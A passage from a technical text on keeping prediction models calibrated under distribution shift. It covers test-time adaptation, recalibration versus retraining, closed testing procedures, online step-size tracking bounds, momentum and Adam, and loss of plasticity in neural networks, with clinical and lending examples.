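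The guarantee still requires covariate shift, a rich enough collection of functions and enough old data. If the mix also changes by age and risk varies with age within each group, the two functions are no longer enough. Adding functions protects against more shifts but requires accurate estimates for smaller groups. With 100 old cases from a group whose risk is 50%, the standard error of the estimated risk is 5 percentage points. With no old cases, multicalibration, like weighting, has no data on the group's risk.

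### Adapting a model without outcomes

Test-time adaptation changes the model itself, using only the inputs it receives after deployment. A well-known method, TENT, adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the entropy of its predictions. For two classes and a predicted probability $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

The entropy of a prediction $p$ is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If $z$ is the log-odds of $p$, the derivative of the entropy with respect to $z$ is $-z\,p(1-p)$. Reducing entropy therefore pushes positive log-odds up and negative log-odds down, whether or not the prediction is right.

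Reducing entropy can improve accuracy when the classes form separate clusters. Suppose a sensor's readings in two equally common classes follow bell curves centred 3 standard deviations apart. With the boundary halfway between the centres, a calibrated classifier is right 93% of the time. If the sensor then drifts by half a standard deviation and the boundary doesn't move, accuracy falls to 91%, while mean confidence stays at about 93%. The closer the boundary is to the middle of a cluster, the more readings lie near it and have high entropy. Reducing entropy therefore moves the boundary back to the gap between the clusters, and accuracy returns to 93%. Importance weights could not have done this, because the drift changed the probability of each class at a given reading.

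But the network can also reduce entropy by multiplying all its log-odds by a larger number, which pushes confidence toward 100% without changing the boundary or the accuracy. If nothing stops this, overconfidence grows from 2 points before adaptation to almost 7 points after it, even though accuracy has improved. The network can reach zero entropy even more simply by putting every case in the same class with complete confidence.

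Related methods, which train a network on old cases with outcomes and new cases without them, show a similar pattern. When Wang and colleagues compared several of these methods, those that were more accurate on new images tended to have a higher ECE. Pampari and Ermon also found poor calibration in such models, and temperature scaling on old data did not always correct it. These results are not for TENT, but they are a reason to check calibration after any adaptation that aims only at accuracy.

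Bahi tried a temperature correction on networks of linked items. It leaves the model unchanged and only matches its mean confidence to an estimate of its accuracy. That estimate is the lower of two, one from ATC and the other from how consistent the model's predictions are when the inputs change slightly.

In one simulated shift, the correction reduced the ECE from 19.1% with the old temperature to 10.0%. On all five real networks, however, it was worse than no recalibration. For a network of Amazon products, the estimated accuracy was 81% but the true accuracy was 38%, so the correction raised the ECE from 8.5% to 43.2%. A single temperature fitted to new outcomes brought the ECE to 2.4% or less on all five.

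## Choosing between recalibration and retraining

Once a team has outcomes from the new data, it can correct a model without assuming a particular kind of shift, but it still has to decide how much of the model to change. Larger updates can correct more kinds of error but need more outcomes, and an update fitted to too few outcomes can make the predictions worse.

### From a new intercept to new inputs

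The smallest update adds one constant to the logit of every predicted probability, so that the average prediction matches the observed frequency. This corrects label shift and any other change that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method for updating* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning unlikely to do harm. Of the original patients, 20% had an indolent cancer, compared with 49% of 278 men in a Dutch screening programme. The fitted constant was 2.58, and the slope was already close to 1. A label shift from 20% to 49% would explain a constant of only about 1.4, so something besides the base rate had changed.

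For a rare outcome, the standard error of the new intercept is about $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of events. Chance typically moves the corrected risks by about 10% with 100 events and about 20% with 25. In *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict coronary aneurysms in children, using data in which they had raised the frequency of the outcome from 2.4% to 49%. On unaltered data, the observed-to-expected ratio was 0.054. Refitting the intercept brought the ratio to 1.00, as it always does on the data used for refitting, but with only 16 events the 95% interval ran from 0.50 to 2.00. The corrected model still overestimated the highest risks, because a new intercept cannot correct errors that differ between high and low risks.

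Refitting both the slope and the constant also corrects predictions that are too extreme or not extreme enough, such as those from the worn sensor. If the logits of the stated probabilities have a standard deviation of 1, the slope's standard error is about the same as the constant's. If the standard deviation is 0.5, estimating the slope with the same precision takes four times as many outcomes. This update fails when the calibration curve has a more complicated shape than a slope and constant can fit.

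A flexible map, such as isotonic regression, can correct an error of any shape as long as the outcome becomes more common as scores rise. Van Calster and colleagues cite a minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve, which is also reasonable here. In a smaller sample, the map fits random variation in the outcomes. Suppose the patient with the highest score has a true risk of 50%. Half the time, this patient has the event, and the top step of the map becomes 100%. Every later patient with a score at least as high then gets a predicted risk of 100%.

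None of these updates can separate patients who have the same score but different risks, as in the earlier example of the new operation. To separate them, the team has to re-estimate the model's coefficients, which takes far more data. When Vergouwe and colleagues re-estimated the seven coefficients of the prostate model, they had 136 men with the outcome, or about 19 per coefficient. The new model was still overfitted, with an expected slope of 0.86 on new patients. Using only the first 100 men lowered the slope to 0.76.

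The most extensive update adds inputs to the model. Adding a new treatment, for example, requires data that include events among both treated and untreated patients. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, Tanner, Keogh and colleagues (2023) simulated a treatment that doctors offered to the oldest patients first. With small groups of new patients each quarter, the model that was not updated came to predict up to three times as many events as occurred. Shifting the intercept every quarter removed most of this error, and re-estimating the model with the treatment as an input removed nearly all of it.

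In a second scenario, patients with another illness could also get the treatment early. Too few of them had both the treatment and an event, so re-estimation was possible in only 5% of the simulated datasets in the first quarter and 32% two quarters later. In the rest, the old model stayed in use, so calibration was worse on average than with a quarterly shift of the intercept.

### Closed testing

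Vergouwe and colleagues propose a procedure that picks the smallest sufficient update. A model with more free parameters always fits the new data at least as well, so the procedure tests whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. It measures the improvement as twice the difference in log-likelihood. If the simpler model is adequate, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average equals the number of extra parameters. For a model with $p$ coefficients besides the intercept, the steps are:

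1. Compare the fully re-estimated model with the original, which has $p+1$ fewer free parameters. If the improvement is not significant at the 5% level, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the re-estimated model with one that has only a new intercept, a difference of $p$ parameters. If the improvement is not significant, shift the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with one that has a new intercept and slope, a difference of $p-1$. If the improvement is not significant, refit those two numbers. If it is significant, use the re-estimated model.

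For the prostate model, the first statistic was 326 for 8 parameters, which is overwhelming evidence that the model needed some update. The second was 7.3 for 7 parameters, which is about what chance would produce, so the procedure shifted only the intercept. A team that made only the first comparison would have adopted the overfitted model, even though almost all of its advantage came from the new intercept.

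An adequate model is updated only if the first test gives a false positive. In simulations, this happened in 7–8% of samples with five events per coefficient and 5–6% of samples with 20 events per coefficient.

A significant result shows that the coefficients have changed, but re-estimating them may not improve predictions. In another example, on deaths after brain injury, the procedure selected re-estimation of the model from 822 patients. After correction for overfitting, the re-estimated model explained 41% of the variation in outcomes by one common measure, while the model with only a new intercept and slope explained 42%. The AUC rose by just 0.01.

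The procedure often keeps the current model when applied to real data. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* applied it to a lung transplant model at 24 quarterly reviews. The procedure kept the current model 12 times, shifted the intercept 3 times, refitted the intercept and slope 4 times and re-estimated the model 5 times. When each review also used the previous three quarters of data, it kept the current model 16 times.

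*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends the procedure to outcomes with several categories, where re-estimation is even more demanding. A full update with four categories and nine inputs has 30 parameters.

Bayesian updating is a compromise between keeping the old coefficients and replacing them. In Tanner and colleagues' version, each coefficient starts from its previous estimate and changes only as far as the new data support. The baseline risk starts with almost no prior information, so recent outcomes largely determine it. This method did best in most of their simulations, but a single update on a million patient records took 12 to 24 hours.

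### When recalibration is enough

The COVID-19 models from New York, monitored on a sliding window of 2,000 patients, needed little more than a new intercept. The 28-day death rate was 23% in the original data and 11% in data from the following two years. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* compares several updates. The table gives the AUC and the average gap between the predicted probability and a smoothed calibration curve for a regression model and for boosted trees.

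| Update | Regression: gap | Regression: AUC | Trees: gap | Trees: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9% | 0.758 | 10.9% | 0.762 |
| Intercept | 2.1% | 0.753 | 1.5% | 0.759 |
| Intercept and slope | 1.6% | 0.755 | 1.6% | 0.759 |
| Re-estimated | 1.4% | 0.749 | 1.5% | 0.749 |
| Re-estimated with newly selected inputs | 1.9% | 0.758 | 1.7% | 0.736 |

Shifting the intercept achieved 93% of the best improvement in calibration for the regression and all of it for the trees. Re-estimating the trees made them worse at ranking patients, probably because a typical window contained only about 220 deaths.

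The improvement in calibration mattered for decisions. Over a wide range of thresholds, acting on the unadjusted models would have been worse than treating everyone or treating no one, whichever was better. The updated models mostly did better than both policies.

### When retraining adds something

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared policies for updating a model, using 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They trained boosted trees on the loans from before 2010 and tested them on each later year. One policy refitted an isotonic map every year, and another retrained the model every year on the previous three years. Two others updated only when the inputs had changed enough. Rahman and Tabassum assumed costs of 5 units for retraining and 1 for recalibration.

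| Policy | AUC | ECE | Brier score | Yearly change in AUC plus ECE | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.608 | 3.5% | 0.1468 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Yearly recalibration | 0.608 | 2.6% | 0.1449 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Yearly retraining | 0.661 | 2.5% | 0.1400 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Triggered: 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations | 0.641 | 3.2% | 0.1429 | 0.029 | 12 |
| Triggered: 1 retraining, 1 recalibration | 0.641 | 2.6% | 0.1425 | 0.035 | 11 |

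(The listed updates of the triggered policies add up to only 7 and 6 units. The totals probably include the first training run.)

Recalibration lowered the ECE about as much as retraining did, at a fifth of the assumed cost. But it improved the Brier score only 28% as much, because it could not improve the model's ranking of borrowers. A lender that needs accurate default rates for groups of loans might need only recalibration, while one that chooses between individual applicants has more reason to retrain.

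Rahman and Tabassum favour the first triggered policy because its AUC and ECE changed least from year to year. That is a weak reason, since a model can perform consistently badly. The second triggered policy had a lower ECE, a better Brier score and a lower cost. They also chose the triggers after seeing all nine years of data, and the uncertainty intervals for the yearly changes overlap heavily.

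Yearly recalibration made the results less stable than no update. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that isotonic regression overfitted noise. Delay seems at least as likely a cause, because an average of more than 100,000 loans a year should limit overfitting, and each map corrects the previous year's error. The delay would be longer in practice, since they assume every loan's outcome is known by the end of the year in which the lender issued it.

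### When updating makes calibration worse

When nothing changed in the simulation by Tanner and colleagues, all the updating methods gave calibration intercepts and slopes further from their targets than the original model did. The original model was fitted to data with about 500 events, since 5% of 10,000 people had an event in a year. Each quarterly update used only about 125 events in one version of the simulation and 25 in the other, so updating replaced a good estimate with a noisier one. When the event rate rose or fell steadily, every method improved calibration, and quarterly updates did better than a single one.

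The same researchers then updated a model that predicts death from COVID-19, using records from a million people in the United Kingdom. They fitted each update to one three-month period and tested it on the next. The table shows the calibration intercept, which should be 0. A negative value means the model predicted too many deaths.

| Test period | No update | New intercept | Re-estimated | Bayesian |
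|---|---|---|---|---|
| August–October 2020 | −2.12 | −0.79 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| November 2020–January 2021 | 0.56 | 3.16 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| February–April 2021 | −0.49 | −0.66 | −1.10 | −1.12 |

A model with its intercept fitted to the quiet months of August to October underpredicted deaths in the winter wave by a factor of roughly 24. The re-estimated and Bayesian models did well that winter, probably because they had a new input, the local rate of COVID-19 cases. In the last period they predicted about three times as many deaths as occurred, and the model without updates did best. Vaccination, which was not an input, may be part of the reason.

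### Choosing the data window

A longer window gives more precise estimates but includes older cases. The next section works out this trade-off mathematically. The best length also depends on which parameters are updated. Re-estimating 12 coefficients at 20 events per coefficient requires 240 events, while 100 may be enough to update the intercept. A hospital with ten events a month could therefore re-estimate the coefficients from the past two years and then fit the intercept to the latest ten months. For a seasonal outcome, as the British example shows, even the most recent quarter may be a poor guide to the next.

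A team can compare window lengths by replaying past data in the order they arrived. The New York researchers chose their 2,000-patient window this way, but they used data up to November 2021, which included most of the period on which they later reported results. Their figures may therefore be slightly too good.

### Testing and reversing an update

Before changing anything, a team should measure how the current model performs on the new data, as *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* advises. It should then fit the update to outcomes up to some date and test it only on later cases. A random split would put cases from the same weeks in both the fitting and test data, so it could not show whether the update still works a month later.

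The test also has to account for the delay in outcomes. The New York researchers applied each update only to patients admitted after the 28-day follow-up had ended. When they ignored this delay in a separate simulation, the results were too optimistic.

Small improvements take many outcomes to confirm. Suppose the current model gives everyone a 10% risk and the update correctly gives 20%. The update's Brier score is better by 0.01 on average, and after about 260 outcomes this difference is twice its standard error. If the update correctly gives 12%, the difference is only 0.0004, and reaching the same certainty takes about 4,200 outcomes.

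An update can also make a model much worse. Tanner and colleagues' first Bayesian update of the British model lowered its C-index, the equivalent of the AUC for survival data, to 0.76, compared with 0.92 for the model without updates. They attribute this mainly to how they converted the old model's estimates into starting values.

A team should therefore keep the old version running in the background and decide in advance when to restore it. One rule uses the betting test described earlier, with the gambler betting on the old version's probabilities against the new version's. The team restores the old version if her wealth reaches 20. If the new version is correct, the chance that the team withdraws it this way is at most 5%. If the old version is badly calibrated by then, the old model with a new intercept is a better fallback.

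In its current guidance on medical devices that use AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that manufacturers describe the changes they plan, how they will develop, validate and implement them, and what the impact will be. The agency reviews this plan with the device, so the manufacturer does not need a new submission for each planned change.

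## How fast an updated model catches up, and where it settles

A team can also update a model after every outcome instead of once a quarter. It then has to decide how far each outcome should move the model. The simplest case is a predictor without inputs that gives everyone the same probability $p$ and, after each outcome $y$ (1 or 0), applies the rule

$$p\leftarrow p+\eta\,(y-p).$$

The step size is $\eta$. With $\eta=0.01$ and $p=10\%$, an event raises $p$ to 10.9% and a non-event lowers it to 9.9%. The rule is a simple case of stochastic gradient descent, which changes a model's parameters after each case in the direction that lowers the loss on that case, here half the squared error. It also makes $p$ a weighted average of past outcomes, in which each outcome counts $1-\eta$ times as much as the one after it.

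### After a sudden jump

Suppose $p$ has settled near 10% when the base rate jumps to $q=20\%$. The average outcome is now $q$, so one update changes the expected gap between $p$ and $q$ from $p-q$ to

$$p+\eta(q-p)-q=(1-\eta)(p-q).$$

The gap shrinks by the same factor after every outcome, and after $n$ outcomes it is $10(1-\eta)^n$ points. It never quite disappears, and $p$ also fluctuates, because each outcome is 0 or 1 and pulls $p$ past the target. If the outcomes are independent, an update turns a variance of $V$ into $(1-\eta)^2V+\eta^2q(1-q)$. In the long run the two are equal, which gives

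$$V=\frac{\eta\,q(1-q)}{2-\eta}.$$

The table compares two step sizes with two other ways of estimating the base rate.

| Rule | Outcomes needed to close 90% of the gap | Long-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Step size 0.01 | 230 | 2.8 points |
| Step size 0.001 | 2,300 | 0.9 points |
| Average of the latest 199 outcomes | 180 | 2.8 points |
| Average of all data, including 10,000 old outcomes | 90,000 | Keeps falling |

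Averaging all the data is the same rule with a step size of $1/t$ at the $t$-th outcome. After 10,000 old outcomes, each step is smaller than 1/10,000, so closing 90% of the gap takes 90,000 new outcomes, or nine for each old one.

A window of 199 outcomes fluctuates exactly as much as the rule with a step size of 0.01. The rule reacts faster at first, because it gives the newest outcomes the most weight, and stays ahead until both have closed about 80% of the gap. The window then finishes sooner, since it drops the last old outcome after 199 new ones. The difference in speed is small, and the rule doesn't need to store any outcomes.

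The better step size depends on how often the base rate jumps. The expected Brier score exceeds the best possible score by the average of $(p-q)^2$. Each jump of 10 points adds a total of about 0.5 to this excess, summed over outcomes, with a step size of 0.01 and about 5 with a step size of 0.001, but fluctuations add more per outcome with the larger step size. If the base rate jumps back and forth between 10% and 20%, the two step sizes have the same average excess when the jumps are about 8,000 outcomes apart. With more frequent jumps, the larger step size is better.

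A team that knows when the jump happened can do better than either. Suppose a monitoring test raises an alarm immediately and the team starts a fresh average from the new outcomes. After 500 outcomes, this average has a standard deviation of 1.8 points and no bias, whereas the rule with a step size of 0.001 is still 6.1 points too low on average. Once the new average covers about 2,000 outcomes, the team can return to the constant step. Late outcomes or a late alarm would delay both the recovery and the return to the constant step.

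### Steady drift

Now suppose that the base rate rises by a small amount $\delta$ after every outcome. Each update shrinks the gap by a fraction $\eta$, and the drift widens it again by $\delta$. The gap stops growing when $\eta$ times the gap equals $\delta$, so the rule ends up behind the base rate by

$$\text{lag}=\frac{\delta}{\eta}.$$

In other words, $p$ is where the base rate was $1/\eta$ outcomes ago. A window with the same fluctuations has exactly the same lag.

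The expected squared error is the squared lag plus the variance. For small step sizes it is about $\delta^2/\eta^2+\eta\,q(1-q)/2$, which is lowest at

$$\eta^\ast=\left(\frac{4\delta^2}{q(1-q)}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If the base rate rises from 10% to 20% over 10,000 outcomes, $\delta$ is 0.001 percentage points per outcome and the best step size is about 0.0015. The next table uses the variance at a base rate of 15%.

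| Step size | Lag | Standard deviation | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 points | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.0015 | 0.7 points | 1.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.0005 | 2.0 points | 0.6 points | 2.1 points |

A more realistic case is a hospital that performs 1,000 heart operations a year, with a death rate of 4% that falls by 0.28 points a year. The best step size is about 0.0009, which gives a memory of roughly a year and a typical error of 0.5 points. For a national registry with 30,000 operations a year, the best step size is about 0.0001, which gives a memory of four months and a typical error of 0.2 points. Thirty times as much data reduces the error only about threefold, because the error falls with the cube root of the amount of data collected per year. If the base rate were fixed, the error would fall with the square root.

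A base rate that wanders at random is harder to follow than one that rises steadily. If it moves up or down by 0.1 points after each outcome, it typically ends up about 10 points from where it started after 10,000 outcomes. The steady rise covered the same distance, but with random movement the best step size is 0.0028 and the typical error is 1.9 points instead of 1.2.

No other rule could improve on how these errors scale. In *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*, Khodadadian (2026) studies a family of updating rules that includes this one, and measures the target's movement by $W$, the sum of its squared changes over $T$ observations. With a well-chosen constant step and an exact starting value, the total squared error stays below $2(\sigma^2T)^{2/3}W^{1/3}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each observation. For the steady rise, that bound is about 1.5 points per outcome,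 close to the actual 1.2.

Khodadadian also proves that, for normally distributed observations and a wide range of $W$, no method can beat this formula by more than a constant factor in the worst case, even if it uses future observations to make its estimates. His constant is about 8,000, so other rules could still do better in practice, but the theorem rules out any method whose worst-case error grows more slowly with noise and drift.

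All these figures assume independent outcomes. If neighbouring outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the variance nearly triples under Khodadadian's formula. At a step size of 0.01, the standard deviation rises from 2.8 to 4.9 points. Infections that spread within households could correlate outcomes in this way, and the best step size would then be smaller.

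### A bound for models with many parameters

Similar results hold when the model has many parameters. Let $\theta_t$ be the parameters after $t$ updates and $\theta_t^\ast$ the best parameters for the current distribution. The distance between them is the tracking error. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, prove that stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size satisfies

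$$E\|\theta_t-\theta_t^\ast\|^2\;\lesssim\;I_t+N+D.$$

The three terms come from the initial error, the noise in the gradients and the drift of the best parameters:

$$I_t=(1-\mu\eta)^t\,\|\theta_0-\theta_0^\ast\|^2,\qquad N=\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}\,\eta,\qquad D=\frac{\Delta^2}{\mu^2\eta^2}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The gradient from a single case has variance at most $\sigma^2$ around the average gradient, and the best parameters move by an expected squared distance of at most $\Delta^2$ per update. The curvature of the expected loss lies between $\mu$ and $L$. The theorem requires $\mu>0$ (strong convexity), so the loss has a single minimum and rises from it at least as steeply as a parabola in every direction. The step size must be at most $1/(2L)$.

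For the one-number rule, $\mu=L=1$, and the three terms are the shrinking gap, the fluctuations and the lag. The step size that minimises the last two terms is

$$\eta^\ast=\sqrt[3]{\frac{2\Delta^2}{\mu\sigma^2}},$$

unless this exceeds $1/(2L)$, in which case the largest permitted step is best. The formula differs from the exact answer for steady drift only in having a 2 where that had a 4, since the bound ignores constant factors. The limit matters only when drift is very fast. For a base rate near 15%, that would take a change of about 9 points per outcome, so estimates of a base rate practically always need the smaller step.

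Curvature determines how quickly each parameter adapts. For a logistic regression with only an intercept, the curvature of the log loss is $q(1-q)$, which is 0.16 at a base rate of 20% and 0.0099 at 1%. With the same step size, the intercept therefore adapts about 16 times more slowly at the lower base rate. The coefficient of an input that only 1% of patients have adapts roughly 100 times more slowly than the intercept, because the other 99% provide no information about it. As predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1, the curvature approaches zero, so the theorem covers logistic regression only if something, such as a penalty on large coefficients, keeps the predictions away from these extremes.

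The bound describes an average over many hypothetical runs, but a team deploys a model only once, so Cutler and colleagues also prove a bound for a single run. It holds with probability $1-\alpha$ at a given time, provided that very large errors in the gradient are rare enough. Its noise and drift terms are larger than those in the average bound by a factor of $\log(e/\alpha)$, up to a constant. For 99% certainty, $\log(e/\alpha)$ is 5.6.

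They also give a schedule that reaches the same final accuracy sooner than the constant step when the initial error is large. It starts with the largest permitted step and, in each later stage, moves the step size halfway towards $\eta^\ast$. This helps for the same reason that a fresh average helped after the jump.

### Momentum and Adam

Most software for training neural networks adds momentum to gradient descent. Each update then includes a fraction $\beta$ of the previous one, often 0.9:

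$$v\leftarrow\beta v-\gamma\,g,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+v,$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\gamma$ the step size. Momentum averages out some of the noise between gradients, but after a change in the data it continues to apply gradients from before the change.

Sahu, Hogan and Wells (2026), in *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization*, extend the three-term bound to momentum. The noise term grows by a factor of $1/(1-\beta)$, or 10 when $\beta=0.9$. They also prove a lower bound, in which momentum takes at least on the order of

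$$\frac{L}{\mu(1-\beta)}$$

updates to catch up after each change. They conclude that plain gradient descent tracks better when drift is the main source of error.

However, the lower bound covers only step sizes up to a constant times $(1-\beta)^2/L$, and much of the lag comes from this limit. If the gradient stays the same for a while, momentum eventually moves the parameters by $\gamma/(1-\beta)$ times the gradient per update, so $\beta=0.9$ acts like a tenfold increase in step size. But the limit on $\gamma$ is then 100 times smaller than without momentum, so the largest effective step the bound covers is still 10 times smaller.

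Sahu and colleagues used larger steps in their experiments than their theory allows, because its limits can be too cautious in practice. The table shows the mean squared tracking error for a simple loss with 100 parameters and a minimum that moved at random.

| Method | Step size $\gamma$ | Step size divided by $1-\beta$ | Error, low noise | Error, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.03 | 1.47 |
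| Plain | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 4.29 |
| Momentum 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 3.90 |
| Momentum 0.9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.17 | 40.67 |

In these rows, at least, most of the apparent harm from momentum comes from taking steps that are too large. Momentum performs very badly at a nominal step size of 0.10, but at 0.01 it performs about as well as plain gradient descent does at 0.10, as expected from the rescaling.

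In the base-rate example, $\beta=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.001$ give a rescaled step size of 0.01. Ten outcomes after the jump, the momentum rule has closed 4% of the gap and the plain rule 10%. The momentum rule then speeds up and closes 90% after about 217 outcomes, slightly sooner than the plain rule's 229. Both rules have the same lag under steady drift. A team that adds momentum to an updating rule should therefore multiply the step size by $1-\beta$ and expect a short delay after sudden changes.

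Adam, the usual method for training large networks, also keeps a running average of squared gradients and takes smaller steps for parameters whose gradients have been large. *Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on Adam's error with separate terms for the two running averages, both of which can become outdated. This bound can be lower than the bound for plain gradient descent when noise dominates and higher when drift dominates. Comparing upper bounds does not prove which method has the smaller error, but the paper's experiments on least squares and three non-convex problems showed the same pattern.

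### Where an updating rule settles

If the data stop changing, an updating rule settles near the parameters with the lowest expected loss, so the final probabilities depend on the choice of loss. If the loss is a proper scoring rule, these are the true probabilities, provided the model can represent them. A model that cannot represent them settles at the best fit available, which may not be calibrated.

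Logistic regression shows the difference. With log loss, the coefficients stop moving on average when

$$E[\hat p-Y]=0\quad\text{and}\quad E[X_j(\hat p-Y)]=0\ \text{ for every input } X_j.$$

The first condition makes the average prediction equal to the base rate, but neither condition guarantees calibration at each predicted probability. Suppose three equally common age groups, coded 0, 1 and 2, have risks of 10%, 10% and 40%. A logistic regression on this code has to change the log-odds by the same amount from each group to the next. Its predictions settle at 7%, 17% and 37%, which average to the correct 20%. However much data the model is fitted to, patients with a predicted risk of 17% fall ill only 10% of the time.

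The best fit also depends on the mix of cases. If the middle group grows from a third of patients to 80%, the regression's predictions for the three groups become 3%, 12% and 33%, although no patient's risk has changed. The regression therefore has to keep adapting under covariate shift, whereas the best fit for a model that can express the true risks stays the same.

Absolute error is lowest at a prediction of 0% for any true risk below 50%, and at 100% for any risk above 50%. The corresponding updating rule moves the prediction $p$ up by $\eta$ after an event and down by $\eta$ after a non-event. With a base rate of 20% and a step size of 0.01, $p$ falls by 0.6 percentage points per outcome on average, so a correct prediction of 20% drops to near zero after about 33 outcomes.

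Developers often give rare events extra weight during training so that the model doesn't ignore them. If each event counts $w$ times, both log loss and the Brier score are lowest at

$$p=\frac{wq}{wq+1-q},$$

which multiplies the true odds by $w$. With a weight of 9, a model settles at 50% when the true risk is 10%. If the risk doubles to 20%, the model moves to 69%. It has adapted to the new data but is as miscalibrated as its loss function requires. Dividing the predicted odds by 9 corrects both figures.

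### Alternating conditions

Step sizes that shrink towards zero remove the fluctuations, so they are common when the data do not change. If the data do change, they can make a rule settle on a probability that is never right. For example, if the base rate alternates between 10% and 30% every 1,000 outcomes, a step size of $1/t$ makes $p$ approach 20%. This is the average base rate, but it is 10 points off in every phase.

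A constant step size keeps $p$ moving, but it may be too small to help much. At a step size of 0.001, $p$ swings on average between about 15% and 25%, reaching each extreme just as the base rate switches back, and the typical error is 9.7 points. At 0.01, the error is 5.3 points. Even the best constant step size, about 0.016, leaves an error of 5 points, to which lag and fluctuations contribute equally.

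If the phases are summer and winter, a model with the season as an input can learn both rates and does not have to relearn them each time. When nobody knows what distinguishes the phases, a team can run several step sizes side by side and give more weight to those that have predicted well. Khodadadian proves that a combination of this kind does almost as well as the best step size in the set, if the team has additional unbiased observations of the target to judge them by. (The next section covers methods with guarantees for arbitrary sequences of outcomes.)

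### Neural networks

The tracking bound does not apply to a whole neural network, because a network's loss has many minima and its curvature is not positive in every direction. Without a convexity-like condition, Sahu and colleagues can bound only Adam's average distance from points where the gradient is zero. A network at such a point may still fit the current data badly.

A network that has trained for a long time can become worse at learning new things, a problem the convex theory leaves out. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks. The one-number rule, by contrast, closes 90% of a gap in 230 outcomes however many times the base rate has jumped.

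In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on thousands of tasks in succession. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 training pictures, and all tasks were about equally hard. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy at every step size was either slightly better than a linear model's or worse.

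In a second experiment, a network began with five classes of photographs and received five more at a time, while still training on all the earlier ones. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. It fell behind after 40 classes, which took only about eight updates, although each was long, with 200 passes through the data. With all 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower.

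Many of the networks' units had become almost inactive, and the rest had become more alike. Penalising large weights often reduced the loss of plasticity, while the Adam optimiser made it worse. Dohare and colleagues largely or completely prevented it with continual backpropagation, which occasionally resets a few of the least useful units to random starting values. In the experiment with 100 classes, this method reset about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates.

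These tasks replaced one problem with another all at once, which is harsher than most changes after deployment. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) tested whether the abruptness matters. They trained a network to memorise random labels for pictures of digits, then repeatedly replaced the labels with new random ones. With abrupt changes, accuracy on the training pictures fell from 100% to the level of guessing within 50 tasks. When the researchers blended the old labels into the new ones in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed nearly perfect.

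Liu and Mou explain this with a local version of the convex argument. If the loss is strongly convex near the current minimum and each change moves that minimum only slightly, the parameters stay in the same valley and gradient descent can follow the minimum. Their proof assumes that the network reaches each new minimum before the next change. The proof supports applying tracking theory to a network that starts near a good minimum when the data drift slowly, but not when a new disease or a new sensor is introduced.

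Gradual change may not be enough to keep a model learning quickly over very long training. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models with 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting the table that represents words) on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of words) per language. After each cycle through the eight, they trained a copy of the model on a ninth language, Vietnamese, and measured how quickly its log loss fell. All the models eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million parameters began to decline after the seventh.

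The number of language blocks before the decline grew roughly with the number of parameters to the power 0.83, so doubling a model's size delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters, this formula implies a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, but a model of that size would be more than three times as large as any tested. The three models that were also trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages declined on that mixture too. The largest of them, with 27 million parameters, fell below its initial learning speed after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Abrupt changes therefore seem to speed up the loss of plasticity, but the loss can occur without them. The effects were small, at a few per cent or less in most of the models.

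None of these experiments measured calibration separately from accuracy or loss. A network that has lost plasticity might still give calibrated probabilities after recalibration, but it would be slow to learn which cases have become riskier.

Linear models do not seem to have this problem. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports theoretical and experimental evidence that even deep networks keep their plasticity if every layer is linear. A team can therefore freeze a network and continuously update only a logistic recalibration map on its output. The tracking bound applies to that map after any number of updates, as long as its curvature stays above zero. If the network also needs updating, the team can occasionally train a second one from scratch on the same data, as Dohare and colleagues did, and switch to it if it performs better on later cases.

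## Online methods whose guarantees hold under any shift

The tracking errors in the previous section depend on how fast the data change, which a team rarely knows in advance. Some updating methods have guarantees that hold for every possible sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses to make the forecasts fail. These guarantees apply to calibration (or, for prediction sets, coverage) averaged over a long run, so the forecast at any particular moment may still be far from the true risk.

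### Why the forecaster has to randomise

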